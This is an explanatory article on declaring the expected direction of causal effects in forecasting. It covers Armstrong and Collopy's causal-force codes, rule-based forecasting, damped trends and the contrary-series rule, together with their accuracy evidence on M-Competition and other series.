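# Declaring the expected direction of causal effects in forecasting and machine learning, and what it does for robustness

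## What does it mean to declare a causal direction?

To declare a causal direction is to state, before fitting a model or issuing a forecast, that a cause raises or lowers an outcome, without saying by how much. Forecasters use these statements to decide how far to trust a recent trend. Economists use them to fix the sign of an effect in an equation, and machine-learning practitioners use them to stop a model's output from moving the wrong way when an input changes.

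Tesla, for example, delivered 1.79 million vehicles in 2024 and 1.64 million in 2025, a drop of 9% and its second annual fall in a row, according to CBS News' *Tesla no longer world's biggest EV maker after its sales drop*. Over the same year, electric car sales worldwide grew by 20% to more than 20 million, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Someone forecasting Tesla's deliveries at the start of 2026 therefore saw falling deliveries in a growing market. Most of what that person knew about the business was not in the delivery figures. The company wanted to sell more cars. A $7,500 US tax credit had just ended, which lowers sales once but not necessarily every year. Rivals had grown stronger, and the Chinese maker BYD had sold 2.26 million vehicles.

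Declaring a direction means reducing all of this to one judgement, which can be wrong, about whether deliveries will on balance tend to rise or fall. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) sets out how to use such judgements when projecting a series forward. Its standard example of a growing series is unit sales in a favourable market, with a firm actively trying to sell more, but it adds that a product facing a clearly superior competitor might belong among the declining series. It is arguable which description fits Tesla, and recent deliveries have not settled the question. They reached a second-quarter record of 480,126 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla deliveries beat forecasts as Europe's rebound brightens outlook*), but the third-quarter total of 486,532 was 2.1% below the year before (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 deliveries slip 2% to 486,532, but beat estimates*).

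### Directions for a series and directions for an input

A series-level declaration, such as "Tesla's deliveries will tend to rise", gives the expected direction of one quantity over time under the combined effect of every factor acting on it, whether or not the forecaster can name them. Armstrong and Collopy call this combined effect causal forces and sort the forces into a few codes, such as growth and decay. They point out that a forecaster can declare growth for a product category without knowing whether the cause is better products, wider distribution, lower prices or a shortage of some substitute. This is much of the appeal, because a full causal model requires data on every variable, an estimate of every effect, and forecasts of the variables themselves, which can be harder to predict than sales.

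"A higher price lowers demand" is an input-level declaration. It means that demand is lower when the price is higher and everything else is the same, and it is not a forecast of next year's demand. The formal version in machine learning is the monotonicity constraint, which prevents a model's output from ever rising (or ever falling) as one input rises and the others stay fixed.

Both kinds of statement come out as "up" or "down", so people confuse them easily, but neither follows from the other. To a first approximation, the change in a product's sales over a year is a sum:

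change in sales ≈ (effect of price × change in price) + (effect of market size × change in market size) + …

An input-level declaration fixes the sign of one input's effect, while a series-level declaration fixes the sign of the total change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra $1,000 on the price of a car reduces sales by 30,000 a year and each extra million buyers in the market adds 40,000. If the price rises by $1,000 while the market gains three million buyers, sales rise by 90,000, even though the price effect is negative. A forecaster who correctly declares that sales will grow therefore can't infer the sign of the price effect. Sales and prices may well rise together for ten years, but it would be a mistake to conclude that higher prices increase sales.

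For example, Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, split the number of road deaths in the United Kingdom into traffic volume and deaths per unit of traffic. More traffic at a fixed death rate means more deaths, and a lower death rate at fixed traffic means fewer, so the direction of each effect is certain. Between 1949 and 1967, traffic grew and the death rate fell. In that case, the two directions don't determine whether total deaths rise or fall, because that depends on which component changes faster. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, call such series complex.

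Series-level declarations also tend to go out of date sooner than input-level ones. Early in an epidemic, the number of cases grows because more cases mean more carriers. Later, immunisation works against the rise, and a forecaster who still declares growth is wrong. The input-level declaration that immunisation reduces infections, other things equal, is true throughout.

### Ways to project a series

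Extrapolation means forecasting a series from its own past values alone. The simplest method is the random walk forecast, which sets every future value equal to the latest one. For Tesla, the forecast is 1.64 million a year indefinitely. Choosing this method means assuming that any past trend was due to chance.

Holt's method keeps two running estimates, a level (where the series now stands) and a trend (how much it changes per period). Each new observation updates both. The new level is a weighted average of the latest observation and the value that the old level and trend had predicted. The new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in level and the old trend. The forecast is a straight line:

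forecast h periods ahead = level + h × trend

Whoever uses it assumes that whatever drove the recent trend will go on driving it.

The damped trend adds one number, a damping factor φ (phi) between 0 and 1, which shrinks the projected change at each further step:

forecast h periods ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

At φ = 1, the damped trend method is the same as Holt's method. At φ = 0, the trend drops out and the forecast is flat, and if the level also equals the latest observation, the forecast is that of a random walk. For values in between, the forecast gradually flattens towards level + trend × φ/(1 − φ). The textbook section *Trend methods* recommends keeping φ between 0.8 and 0.98, because smaller values damp very strongly and larger ones are hard to tell from no damping.

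Here are the three methods applied to the Tesla figures, in millions of vehicles. The level is 1.64 and, for simplicity, the trend is the latest annual change, −0.15.

| Years ahead | Random walk | Holt's method | Damped trend, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| Far future | 1.64 | reaches zero in year 11 | 1.04 |

After one year the methods differ modestly. After six, Holt's forecast is less than half the random walk's, and the whole difference comes from an assumption about a single fall. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) found that straight-line forecasts do worse relative to damped ones as the horizon grows. On 1,001 business, economic and demographic series from a forecasting competition, the average percentage errors one period ahead were 8.7% for the straight line and 8.3% for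 the damped version. Eighteen periods ahead they were 24.8% and 21.7%.

Damping treats rises and falls alike, and software usually estimates φ from the series itself. A declared direction gives a reason from outside the series to damp one and not the other. In a series with growth forces, Armstrong and Collopy would extrapolate a rising trend without damping and damp a falling one.

### Noise and shrinkage

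Every record mixes lasting patterns with accidents such as a strike, a late shipment or a mild winter. A model that fits the accidents, or noise, describes the past well but forecasts badly. An extra adjustable parameter cannot worsen the fit to past data, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, used a computer search to find the best-fitting parameters for 3,003 series. The search selected some form of trend or drift in about 99% of them and almost never selected the plain random walk. A trend that improves the fit may not last, however, and the same search damped the trend or drift in 70% to 84% of the series, depending on how it started.

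When Armstrong and colleagues had a computer search for the best weights for their own forecasting rules, accuracy improved on the data used for the search but often got worse on series they had set aside as a check. For the same reason, *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), a checklist of 32 principles, warns against choosing a time-series model by its fit to the data used to build it.

Shrinkage is the usual remedy. The analyst pulls a noisy estimate towards zero, or towards some other fixed value, and accepts a small systematic error in return for less random error. A baseball player's batting average shows the logic. Say a player hits .500 over the first three games of a season after a lifetime average of .270. Three games are mostly luck, so a sensible forecast puts perhaps a tenth of the weight on them and the rest on the lifetime figure:

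0.1 × .500 + 0.9 × .270 = .293

Damping shrinks a trend towards zero, and the random walk shrinks it all the way to zero. A declared direction can be seen as a guide to which estimates to shrink. Estimates that agree with it stay as they are, and those that contradict it are shrunk towards zero or set to zero.

### Measuring error

Comparing forecasting methods across series of very different sizes requires an error measure that accounts for scale, since an error of 1,000 is small for national car sales but large for a village shop. The absolute percentage error divides the size of the miss by the actual value. The median absolute percentage error, or MdAPE, is the middle value of these errors over a set of forecasts. For errors of 2%, 3%, 5%, 9% and 140%, the MdAPE is 5%, while the mean is almost 32%, nearly all of it due to the 140% error.

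The relative absolute error divides a method's absolute error by the random walk's absolute error on the same series. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) proposed it in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*. For example, if a model forecasts 120, the random walk forecasts 105 and the actual value is 115, the absolute errors are 5 and 10, so the relative absolute error is 0.50. A value below 1 means the method beat the random walk. The ratio becomes very large when the random walk is almost exactly right, so they capped it at 10 and set a floor of 0.01 before averaging.

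The choice of error measure can change which forecasting method ranks best. Armstrong and Collopy used each measure to rank eleven or more extrapolation methods on separate samples of about 20 series, then checked how well the rankings agreed across samples, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Root mean square error, which squares each miss and so gives the most weight to the largest, scored only 0.20. The median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) scored 0.40 and the average relative absolute error 0.53. Armstrong and Collopy concluded that the MdAPE suits comparisons over many series and the median relative absolute error suits comparisons over few. A difference of a few per cent in MdAPE on 20 series is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

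Many machine-learning models predict a yes or no, such as whether a borrower will default, and percentage errors make no sense for such predictions. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two borrowers who later defaulted got risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two who repaid got 0.6 and 0.1. The defaulter has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged, although the predicted risks would then be badly off.

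### Robustness and auditability

People call a method robust when it holds up under strain, but it can withstand one kind of strain and fail under another.

The mildest is scarcity, where conditions stay the same but the method has few observations to learn from and is judged by its accuracy on new data. The danger is fitting noise, and shrinkage is a natural defence.

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is fitted and those in which it is used. The end of the US tax credit for electric cars is an example. A demand model fitted to years when American buyers could get $7,500 back has no data from the market without the credit, and more data from those years would not fix that. Declaring that higher prices lower demand might still help, because this is probably true with or without the credit, even if the size of the effect has changed.

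Deliberate manipulation differs from both because someone chooses the inputs to fool the model. For example, a spammer may add harmless words to a message until the filter lets it through. A method resists manipulation if such changes do not shift its output in the manipulator's favour. High accuracy on ordinary messages does not guarantee this resistance.

The declaration itself may also be wrong, and a method that suppresses accidental falls in the forecast will suppress real ones too. Suppose a forecaster declares growth for Tesla and deliveries keep dropping by 150,000 a year. After two years the random walk forecast is 300,000 vehicles too high, while the damped forecast in the table above is about 84,000 too high. A method's tolerance of a wrong declaration is measured by how much accuracy it loses in such a case, which depends on how firmly it enforces the declaration.

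Auditability is distinct from robustness. It is the ability of an outsider, such as a regulator, customer or court, to check what a model will do, including on cases that have not come up yet. With an input-level declaration, the outsider can raise the price, hold every other input fixed, and check whether predicted demand ever rises. A single counterexample shows that the model violates the declaration, but failing to find one does not prove that it complies. With a series-level declaration, the outsider can check immediately whether the forecast respected it, but must wait for events to learn whether it was true. An input-level declaration can also be wrong about the world, and the test would not reveal this, because a model that complies with a wrong declaration still passes.

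## How does rule-based forecasting turn a declared direction into a forecast?

Rule-based forecasting combines four extrapolations of each series, weighting them according to the series' features, including the direction the forecaster has declared. The method is an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from specialists. Collopy and Armstrong published the first full rule set in 1992. They combined methods because no single one had done well on every type of data and at every horizon.

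### Collecting the rules

The forecasting literature offered general advice, such as to be conservative about trends when uncertainty is high, but it rarely specified when the advice applied or how to apply it numerically. Experts had few firm views either. When Collopy and Armstrong asked 49 practitioners and academics whether simple models forecast very random series better than sophisticated ones, 32% agreed, 24% disagreed and 44% had no opinion.

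Protocol analysis, in which experts think aloud while doing a task, worked better. Five forecasting researchers, including Armstrong, each looked at plots of six time series with their titles and dates and described on tape how they would forecast them. Even those who thought they had already explained their methods in an interview raised new points. The experts overlooked conditions absent from the six series, so the sessions continued with one expert for several months.

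The developers had to turn the experts' remarks into numbers. Armstrong and colleagues recall that one expert advised reducing an irregular trend by a "fair amount". The developers took this to mean 25% a year, then tried 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% on 18 series. They moved towards whatever improved accuracy, but not far from the starting value, and dropped changes that made no sense to them. Many of the numbers are based on little data. The rule for an unusual final observation, for instance, applied to only two series.

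### From four extrapolations to one forecast

The first rules clean the data. They delete early years that belong to a different process, such as a product launch, and take logarithms if the analyst expects growth in percentage terms. They also adjust unusual observations. For example, Collopy and Armstrong thought General Motors' sales for 1970 looked out of line, then learned that a strike had cost the company 20% of its annual sales. When the last observation is unusual like this, the program replaces it with the average of that observation and its own forecast for the year.

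Rule-based forecasting then runs four methods. The random walk projects no trend. A linear regression fits a straight line through the whole history, and its slope is the basic trend. Holt's and Brown's methods are forms of exponential smoothing that follow recent movements, and Holt's supplies the recent trend.

The program combines these four methods into two models, one for the short range and one for the long range, because different things drive sales next year and sales in six years. Each model estimates the level and the trend separately. For the short-range level, the starting weights are 20% on the random walk (the latest observation), 0% on the regression, and 40% each on Holt's and Brown's methods. Rules then adjust these weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 100%.

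One such rule applies to series that have jumped to a new level in the past. It moves ten percentage points of weight from Holt's and Brown's methods to the latest observation, because the series may have jumped again. If the latest observation is 100, Holt's level 96 and Brown's 94, the estimated level rises from 96.0 to 96.5. Most rules make small adjustments like this one.

By Armstrong and Collopy's 1993 count, 23 of the 99 rules use causal forces. Some of these rules adjust the level, giving slightly more weight to errors in the expected direction. Suppose the program forecast 100 for last year and the actual value was 110. If the forecaster has declared growth, the program adds 15% of the error, or 1.5, to the level. If the forecaster has declared decay, it adds 10%, or 1.0.

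The last step blends the two models. For annual data, the forecast starts with the short-range model alone and shifts to the long-range model over about six years. If the two models predict opposite directions, the shift is faster when the declared force matches the long-range model's direction and slower when it matches the short-range model's.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the ecologist Paul Ehrlich that the real prices of five metals, all of which had been rising, would not be higher ten years later. Armstrong and colleagues coded the expected direction of the prices as "decay", since better extraction, cheaper transport and new substitutes tend to push prices down. Their forecast for chromium blends the recent trend with the long-term one, so it rises at first and then turns down as the falling long-term trend takes over. Simon won on all five metals, but the forecasters coded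 the series years after the outcome was known, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

### The six codes

In rule-based forecasting, the forecaster declares the expected direction by choosing one of six codes. Armstrong and colleagues say that a person who knows the field can code a series in less than a minute, and that the code usually needs revising only when the forecaster expects conditions to change.

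| Code | Direction after a rising trend | Direction after a falling trend | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Up | Unit sales, macroeconomic totals |
| Decay | Down | Down | Production costs of technical goods |
| Opposing | Down | Up | Inventory as a share of sales, staff loss rates |
| Regressing | Towards a known mean | Towards a known mean | Batting averages, share of births that are male |
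| Supporting | Up | Down | House prices, perhaps |
| Unknown | None | None | Exchange rates |

An opposing force works through people's reactions. When inventory gets high, the cost of holding it leads managers to cut back, and when it runs low, poor service leads them to reorder. Forecasters label a force "unknown" when they know too little or when the known factors conflict and their net effect is unclear.

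Regressing is the only code that requires a number as well as a direction. The program calculates the slope that would bring the series back to its mean in the time remaining in a typical return, and gives that slope 80% of the weight in the long-range trend. If a series is at 60, its mean is 50, and three years remain of a typical eight-year return, the slope is about −3.3 a year.

### Why nobody found a supporting series

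A supporting force pushes a series further in whichever direction it has been going, so the trend itself has to be one of the causes. House prices might behave this way if buyers take rising prices as a sign of a good neighbourhood and falling prices as a sign of a bad one. Armstrong and Collopy (2001), in *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, add the seventeenth-century Dutch tulip craze and twentieth-century internet stocks as examples. But they write that they had never found a supporting force in years of work with hundreds of series. In the 1993 study, none of the 79 series with clear forces were coded as supporting, although about 8% of the 25 unclear ones were.

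Holt's method extends every trend, rising or falling, so anyone who uses it assumes that causal forces support the trend in every series. This assumption often does no harm. In 84 of the 126 annual series that Armstrong and Collopy examined in 1993, the recent trend and the declared force pointed the same way, so extrapolating the trend was reasonable. The assumption matters in the other 42, especially in the 20 where trend and force conflicted.

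The coding method may partly explain why no series were coded as supporting. When sales are rising in an expanding market, the growth and supporting codes imply the same direction until the trend turns down, and a coder who can think of a reason for growth will naturally choose growth. The claim that supporting forces are rare is therefore plausible for sales and economic totals, which made up much of the data, but less certain for asset prices.

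### Comparing the force with the trends

To set the trend, the program checks whether the basic and recent trends point the same way and whether the declared force agrees with them. Armstrong and Collopy's 1993 decision tree has six possible outcomes, each with settings for the weight on the random walk, the mix of the two trends, and the damping.

| Declared force | Basic and recent trends | Random-walk weight | Trend mix | Damping |
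|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Both agree with the force | None | Balanced | None |
| Known | Only the recent trend conflicts | None | Mostly basic | Moderate |
| Known | Only the basic trend conflicts | None | Mostly recent | Moderate |
| Known | Both conflict | Considerable | Mostly recent | Strong |
| Unknown | Same direction | Modest | Balanced | Moderate |
| Unknown | Different directions | Modest | Balanced | Strong |

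If a growth series has a rising long-term trend but has dipped in the last few years, only the recent trend conflicts with the force, so the program relies mainly on the long-term rise and damps it moderately. If the series has fallen for its whole history, both trends conflict, and the program extrapolates much less. The 2001 version of the tree also puts weight on the random walk when only one trend conflicts. This fits the 1992 rules better, because they move 15 points to the random walk whenever the two trends disagree.

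The table's wording is stronger than the rules it summarizes. In the short-range model, the starting weights for the trend are 0% on the random walk, 20% on the regression and 40% each on Holt's and Brown's methods. When both trends conflict with the force, the random walk rises to 15%, the regression falls to 0%, and Holt's and Brown's methods together get the other 85%. "Considerable" weight on the random walk can therefore mean 15%, although other warning signs raise it. An unstable recent trend, for example, adds 20 percentage points.

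Damping has a larger effect over long horizons. Each trend that conflicts with the force adds 5 percentage points to the annual damping of the long-range model. The program adds further damping based on how poorly a straight line fits the history, and doubles that amount if the long-range trend runs against the force.

Apart from the regressing code, these rules never create a trend in the declared direction. If every method estimates a fall, declaring growth makes the projected fall smaller but never turns it into a rise.

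### The contrary-series rule

Armstrong and Collopy also tested a much simpler version that works without the other rules. If the extrapolated trend conflicts with the declared force, this version uses the latest value as the forecast. If they agree, it extrapolates the trend as usual. A series whose trend conflicts with its declared force is called contrary. A growth series is contrary when its trend is falling, a decay series when its trend is rising, and a regressing series when its trend is moving away from the mean. An opposing series is always contrary, because its force by definition runs against the trend.

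Suppose a series stands at 100, its estimated trend is −4 a year, and the forecaster has declared growth. The trend conflicts with the declared direction, so the rule sets the trend to zero. The table compares the result with Holt's method and with a damped trend with a factor of 0.8.

| Years ahead | Holt's method | Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | Contrary-series rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 100 |
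| 3 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 100 |
| 6 | 76.0 | 88.2 | 100 |

The full rule set gives a forecast between those of Holt's method and the contrary-series rule. Assume that all the trended methods estimate a trend of −4, that a straight line explains 70% of the variation in the history, and that nothing else about the series is unusual. The random walk has a 15% weight and no trend, so it reduces the combined trend to −3.4. The damping is 10% for the two conflicting trends plus 10% for the imperfect fit, so each year's fall is 20% smaller than the one before. The falls total about 12.5 after six years, and the long-range model forecasts roughly 87.

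With these numbers, the 99 rules give nearly the same forecast as the damped trend. Gardner reported in *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing* (1999) that a damped trend fitted to minimise average absolute error performed about as well as the rule base. But the damped trend forecasts 88 whether the forecaster expects growth or decay. If the forecaster had declared decay, the falling trend would agree with that declaration and the 99 rules would give about 79.

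The large number of rules is a practical drawback. Adya, who replicated the system, corrected ten of the 99 rules in *Corrections to rule-based forecasting* (2000), so calculations from the original version are approximate. A later version dropped one of the four methods and needed only 64 rules. Adya and Lusk, in *Rule Based Forecasting [RBF]*, proposed a smaller core set because people struggle to apply 99 rules by judgement. But the contrary-series rule needs only a trend estimate and a code for the expected direction, and a user can add it to any forecasting software that extrapolates trends.

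### Changing one code

Armstrong and colleagues used mail sent by members of the US Congress to show how much the declared direction can change a forecast. From what they knew of Congress, growth seemed the obvious code. They then imagined a 1976 rule change that made members pay for their own mailings. The history up to that point is the same, but the code becomes decay, and the two forecasts differ widely.

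In an invented example, mail stands at 100 and rises by 4 a year, with the same fit as before. Under the contrary-series rule, the six-year forecast is 124 if the code is growth and 100 if it is decay. Under the 1992 rules, the long-range model gives about 121 for growth and 113 for decay.

A decay code slows the projected rise in mail but does not produce a fall, even though making members pay might well cut the volume sharply in a single year. The code does not specify the size or timing of a change. A forecaster who expects a sudden drop has to estimate it separately and adjust the level.

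### When the forces conflict

A single code does not suit a series that strong forces push in both directions, such as UK road deaths. The forecaster can code the series as unknown, which makes the forecast cautious but ignores what they know about each force. Armstrong and Collopy suggested in 1993 that splitting the series was more promising.

The forecaster looks for components that multiply to give the original series, where the forces on each component act in one direction. For road deaths, the forecaster codes traffic volume as growth and the death rate as decay, extrapolates each separately, and multiplies the results.

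Forecasting traffic and the death rate separately can predict a rise in deaths followed by a fall, which a straight line through total deaths cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traffic is 100 and rising by 5 a year, while the death rate is 80 and falling by 3 a year. Deaths are now 100 × 80 = 8,000, up from 95 × 83 = 7,885 the year before. A straight line based on that rise of 115 reaches 9,150 after ten years. Traffic reaches 150 and the death rate 50 in that time, so the separate forecasts give 7,500 deaths. In this forecast, deaths rise for about three years and then decline, because each further cut in the death rate applies to more traffic.

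The same idea applies to inventories. Armstrong and Collopy describe French inventories as subject to growth forces, because the economy and prices were growing, and to opposing forces, because firms correct inventories that are too high or too low. They propose forecasting the size of the economy and the ratio of inventories to it separately.

Splitting a series also multiplies the errors. If the forecasts of two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Armstrong and colleagues therefore set two conditions in 2005. The forecaster must know enough to find components with consistent forces and be able to forecast each one fairly accurately. To check the second condition, the forecaster can hold back some early data, forecast it and measure the errors. When no such data exist, the component's past variability may be a substitute.

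### Shifting the range as well as the forecast

Forecasters often give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the actual value with a stated probability such as 95%. The usual interval extends equally far above and below the forecast. Armstrong and Collopy argued in 2001 that this is wrong for contrary series, because the actual values tend to end up on the side that the declared force points to. They proposed the following procedure:

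1. Choose a forecasting method, and if it projects a trend in fixed amounts, convert the forecasts and actual values to logarithms.
2. Use the method's past forecast errors to build a symmetric interval.
3. If the series is contrary, forecast no trend and move the interval in the direction of the force.
4. Convert the interval back to the original units.

For contrary series with growth forces, they suggested shifting the prediction interval up by about 20%, the median amount by which Holt's forecasts had been too low for such series. If the no-trend forecast is 100 and the interval runs from 80 to 125, the shifted interval runs from 96 to 150, which leaves the forecast near the bottom of the range. Someone who believed the shifted interval would have reason to raise the forecast too, but the procedure keeps it at 100.

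The paper presents the shift as speculation and does not test how often the adjusted intervals contain the actual value. It illustrates the shift with one series, French car production, where some actual values were above the original upper limit and a 20% shift would have brought them all inside. The 20% comes from forecasts that extrapolated the contrary trend, but the procedure applies it to forecasts that do not. On 225 contrary forecasts, switching to the random walk made the errors only slightly more symmetric. The remaining asymmetry supports some shift, but the right amount could be smaller than 20%.

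## Did declared directions make those forecasts more accurate?

Rule-based forecasting beat standard methods on annual economic data, by a small margin one year ahead and a large one six years ahead. The declared directions account for about a quarter of the improvement at six years, and the other rules account for the rest. A damped trend with no declarations did as well as the full system one year ahead, but not six years ahead. The method's developers ran almost all the tests.

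### The whole system

Collopy and Armstrong used 126 annual series from the M-Competition, a forecasting contest published in 1982 in which researchers applied rival methods to the same data. The series include company sales, industrial output, national accounts and population figures, and typically have about 20 years of history. Collopy and Armstrong held back the last six years of each series and forecast them from a single starting point.

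They tuned the rules on 36 series and forecast 18 others. They then added those 18 to the tuning set, retuned, and forecast 36 more, and repeated the process for the last 36. In all, they forecast 90 series using rules tuned on other data. The main benchmark was the equal-weights combination, a plain average of several smoothing methods, which earlier studies had found hard to beat. The table, from Armstrong and colleagues, gives the MdAPE in per cent, averaged over the three rounds. The "typical single method" is the middle performer among nine standard methods from the competition.

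| Method | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 5.8 | 26.0 |
| Typical single method | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Equal-weights combination | 3.5 | 20.7 |
| Rule-based forecasting | 3.0 | 11.9 |

The rules' error was 13% lower than that of the equal-weights combination one year ahead and 42% lower six years ahead. Collopy and Armstrong ran nine significance tests, comparing the methods in each round at one year, at six years and over the whole horizon. The rules were more accurate in all nine comparisons, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in five.

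The 42% figure somewhat overstates the rules' advantage, because the equal-weights combination was a weak benchmark six years ahead, where it did worse than the typical single method. The margin also varied a lot between rounds. In the second round, the six-year errors were 9.1% for the rules and 21.9% for the combination. In the third, they were 14.2% and 18.4%, even though the rules had been tuned the most by then. The combination also had the lower mean percentage error in the third round.

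The rules beat the equal-weights combination only on series where the coders could name a direction. On those 104 series, the rules' median error over the six years was 55% of the random walk's, against 71% for the combination. On the 22 series with an unknown direction, the figures were 87% and 83%. This fits the idea that declaring directions made the rules more accurate. But the combination, which ignores the declarations, also did better on the 104 series than on the 22, so the 104 were probably easier to forecast.

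### With the declarations switched off

In 1993 Armstrong and Collopy ran the same rules twice on the 104 series, once with their codes and once with every series set to unknown, to separate the effect of the codes from that of the other rules. Each of them coded every series independently, and one recoded them all about three months later. They classed a direction as unclear if they disagreed, if the repeat coding differed, or if either felt unsure. The table gives the MdAPE in per cent.

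| Series | One year, codes off | One year, codes on | Six years, codes off | Six years, codes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 clear | 2.88 | 2.85 | 14.34 | 12.28 |
| 25 unclear | 3.52 | 3.36 | 13.03 | 13.93 |
| All 104 | 2.98 | 2.85 | 14.26 | 12.53 |

Declaring the directions cut the error by about 4% one year ahead and 12% six years ahead. The six-year gain came from the series with clear directions, where it was 14%. On the series with unclear directions, declaring them raised the six-year error by 7%, and the errors relative to the random walk rose at both horizons. The one-year MdAPE improved slightly, and none of the differences on these series was statistically significant. Armstrong and Collopy advise against using a direction that is unclear.

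One copy of their results gives a relative error of 0.109 for six-year-ahead forecasts of all 104 series with the direction codes in use. This looks like a misprint for 0.409. The errors for the clear and unclear series, 0.328 and 0.814, average out to about 0.41 across all 104 series, and the 15% reduction from 0.479 reported in the paper also gives about 0.41.

The declarations explain about a quarter of the system's lead over the equal-weights combination six years ahead, and about a fifth one year ahead. On the same 104 series, the six-year error was 19.6% for equal weights, 14.3% for the rules without declarations, and 12.5% for the rules with them. One year ahead, the declarations supplied 0.13 of the 0.62-percentage-point reduction in error.

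Even a quarter may be too high, because the authors had tuned the rules with the codes on, and retuning them with the codes off might have recovered some of the loss. By the final version of the rules, they had also tuned on 90 of the 126 series, so at least 68 of the 104 had already been used for tuning.

The codes seem to have improved accuracy mostly by letting the rules extrapolate rising trends in full, and only slightly by restraining falling ones. Of the 79 clear series, 92% had a growth code, 96% had a rising long-term trend and 96% had a rising recent trend, so at least 84% had all three. The rules extrapolate the trend in full for such a series, but when the code is unknown they damp the trend and give some weight to the random walk.

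That suited the data, because M-Competition series tended to outgrow their forecasts. Of the actual values, 33% fell above the 95% intervals around Holt's six-year forecasts and 9% fell below them, compared with the expected 2.5% on each side. Armstrong and Collopy do not report a control run with every series coded as growth, so it is hard to know what their judgement of each series added beyond the general expectation that economies grow.

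### Trends that run against the declaration

The contrary-series rule, which drops a trend that conflicts with the declared direction, is easier to test because it works without the other rules. Armstrong and Collopy compared Holt's method, which extrapolates the trend, with the random walk, which does not, on all 126 series. Over six years, the error of Holt's method was 0.52 times the random walk's on the 84 series where the trend agreed with the declared direction, and 0.67 times on the 22 with an unknown direction. On the 20 contrary series it was 1.10 times the random walk's, so extrapolating the trend made those forecasts less accurate.

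On the 20 contrary series, dropping the trend cut the MdAPE from 8.3% to 6.8% one year ahead and from 19.9% to 11.9% six years ahead, reductions of 18% and 40%. But by the geometric mean of the relative errors, Holt's method was more accurate at six years, with 0.90 of the random walk's error. The paper does not discuss this conflict, which a handful of forecasts could produce with only 20 series.

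Armstrong and Collopy then took four more data sets and looked only at the contrary forecasts. In the table, "short" means one period ahead and "long" means six years ahead, or 18 quarters for the Navy data. The errors are MdAPEs in per cent.

| Data set | Short forecasts | Holt's | Random walk | Long forecasts | Holt's | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese epidemics | 121 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 95 | 133.0 | 71.8 |
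| Unit product sales | 60 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 32 | 28.1 | 18.0 |
| US Navy personnel | 688 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 535 | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| Economic and demographic | 74 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 61 | 35.6 | 16.2 |

The random walk was more accurate in all eight comparisons. Its errors, averaged over the four data sets, were about 17% lower at short range and 43% lower at long range.

Only two of the four data sets test a declared direction. The authors had no information about the forces on the Navy's staffing levels, so they assumed that these behave like inventories and treated every forecast as contrary. In the epidemics data, they counted a forecast as contrary once the trend in cases had begun to weaken, which anyone can see in the series without knowing its causes. They judged the direction series by series only for the product sales data and the economic and demographic data, which supply 134 of the 943 short-range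 forecasts and 93 of the 723 long-range ones. Long-range errors in these two data sets fell by 36% and 55%, so the result still holds, but for far fewer forecasts.

The forecasts also overlap. The authors moved the starting point forward one period at a time, so six-year forecasts made in 1960 and 1961 have five years in common. They report significance beyond the 0.001 level for every comparison, but their test treats the forecasts as independent.

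A forecaster who adopts the rule will not see errors fall by 43% overall, because most trends agree with the declared direction and the rule then changes nothing. In the three economic data sets (the M-Competition, product sales, and the economic and demographic series), about 20% of the forecasts were contrary. The authors' estimate of the overall gain over Holt's method is therefore:

short range: 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036, or under 4%

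six years ahead: 0.44 × 0.20 = 0.088, or almost 9%

For comparison, they put the gain from averaging two extrapolation methods at about 7%.

### Which side the errors fall on

If a declared direction carries information, actual values should tend to fall on the declared side of forecasts that contradict it. Armstrong and Collopy tested this in 2001 by applying Holt's method to 18 M-Competition series and 26 other economic series. Of roughly 4,000 forecasts, 671 contradicted the declared direction, and in 81% of those the actual value lay on the declared side. The share rose from 69% one year ahead to 89% six years ahead. It was higher for growth and decay codes (85%) than for opposing codes (71%).

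The misses on contrary decay series were even larger than the 20% median shortfall on growth series, with a median forecast 26% too high.

However, these 671 forecasts come from only 20 series, and the three series with opposing forces account for 279 of them. The authors concede that the dependence between forecasts makes the results look more significant than they are. The 26 economic series were also in the 1993 tests, so the study adds a new measure more than new data.

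A series that stays level would produce the same pattern. If Holt's method projects a fall and nothing happens, the actual value is higher than the forecast even though the series has not grown. The errors were still lopsided after 225 of these forecasts were switched to the random walk, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that the series actually moved in the declared direction. But 162 of the 225 came from two series with opposing forces, so this evidence is very limited.

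### Splitting a series with conflicting forces

Decomposition, or splitting a series into components, has the most uneven record. Armstrong and colleagues tried it on UK road deaths, injuries and accidents, first testing whether the components were predictable enough. Splitting the series cut the error by 16% for the 150 forecasts where the test recommended it, but raised the error by 42% for the 75 where it did not.

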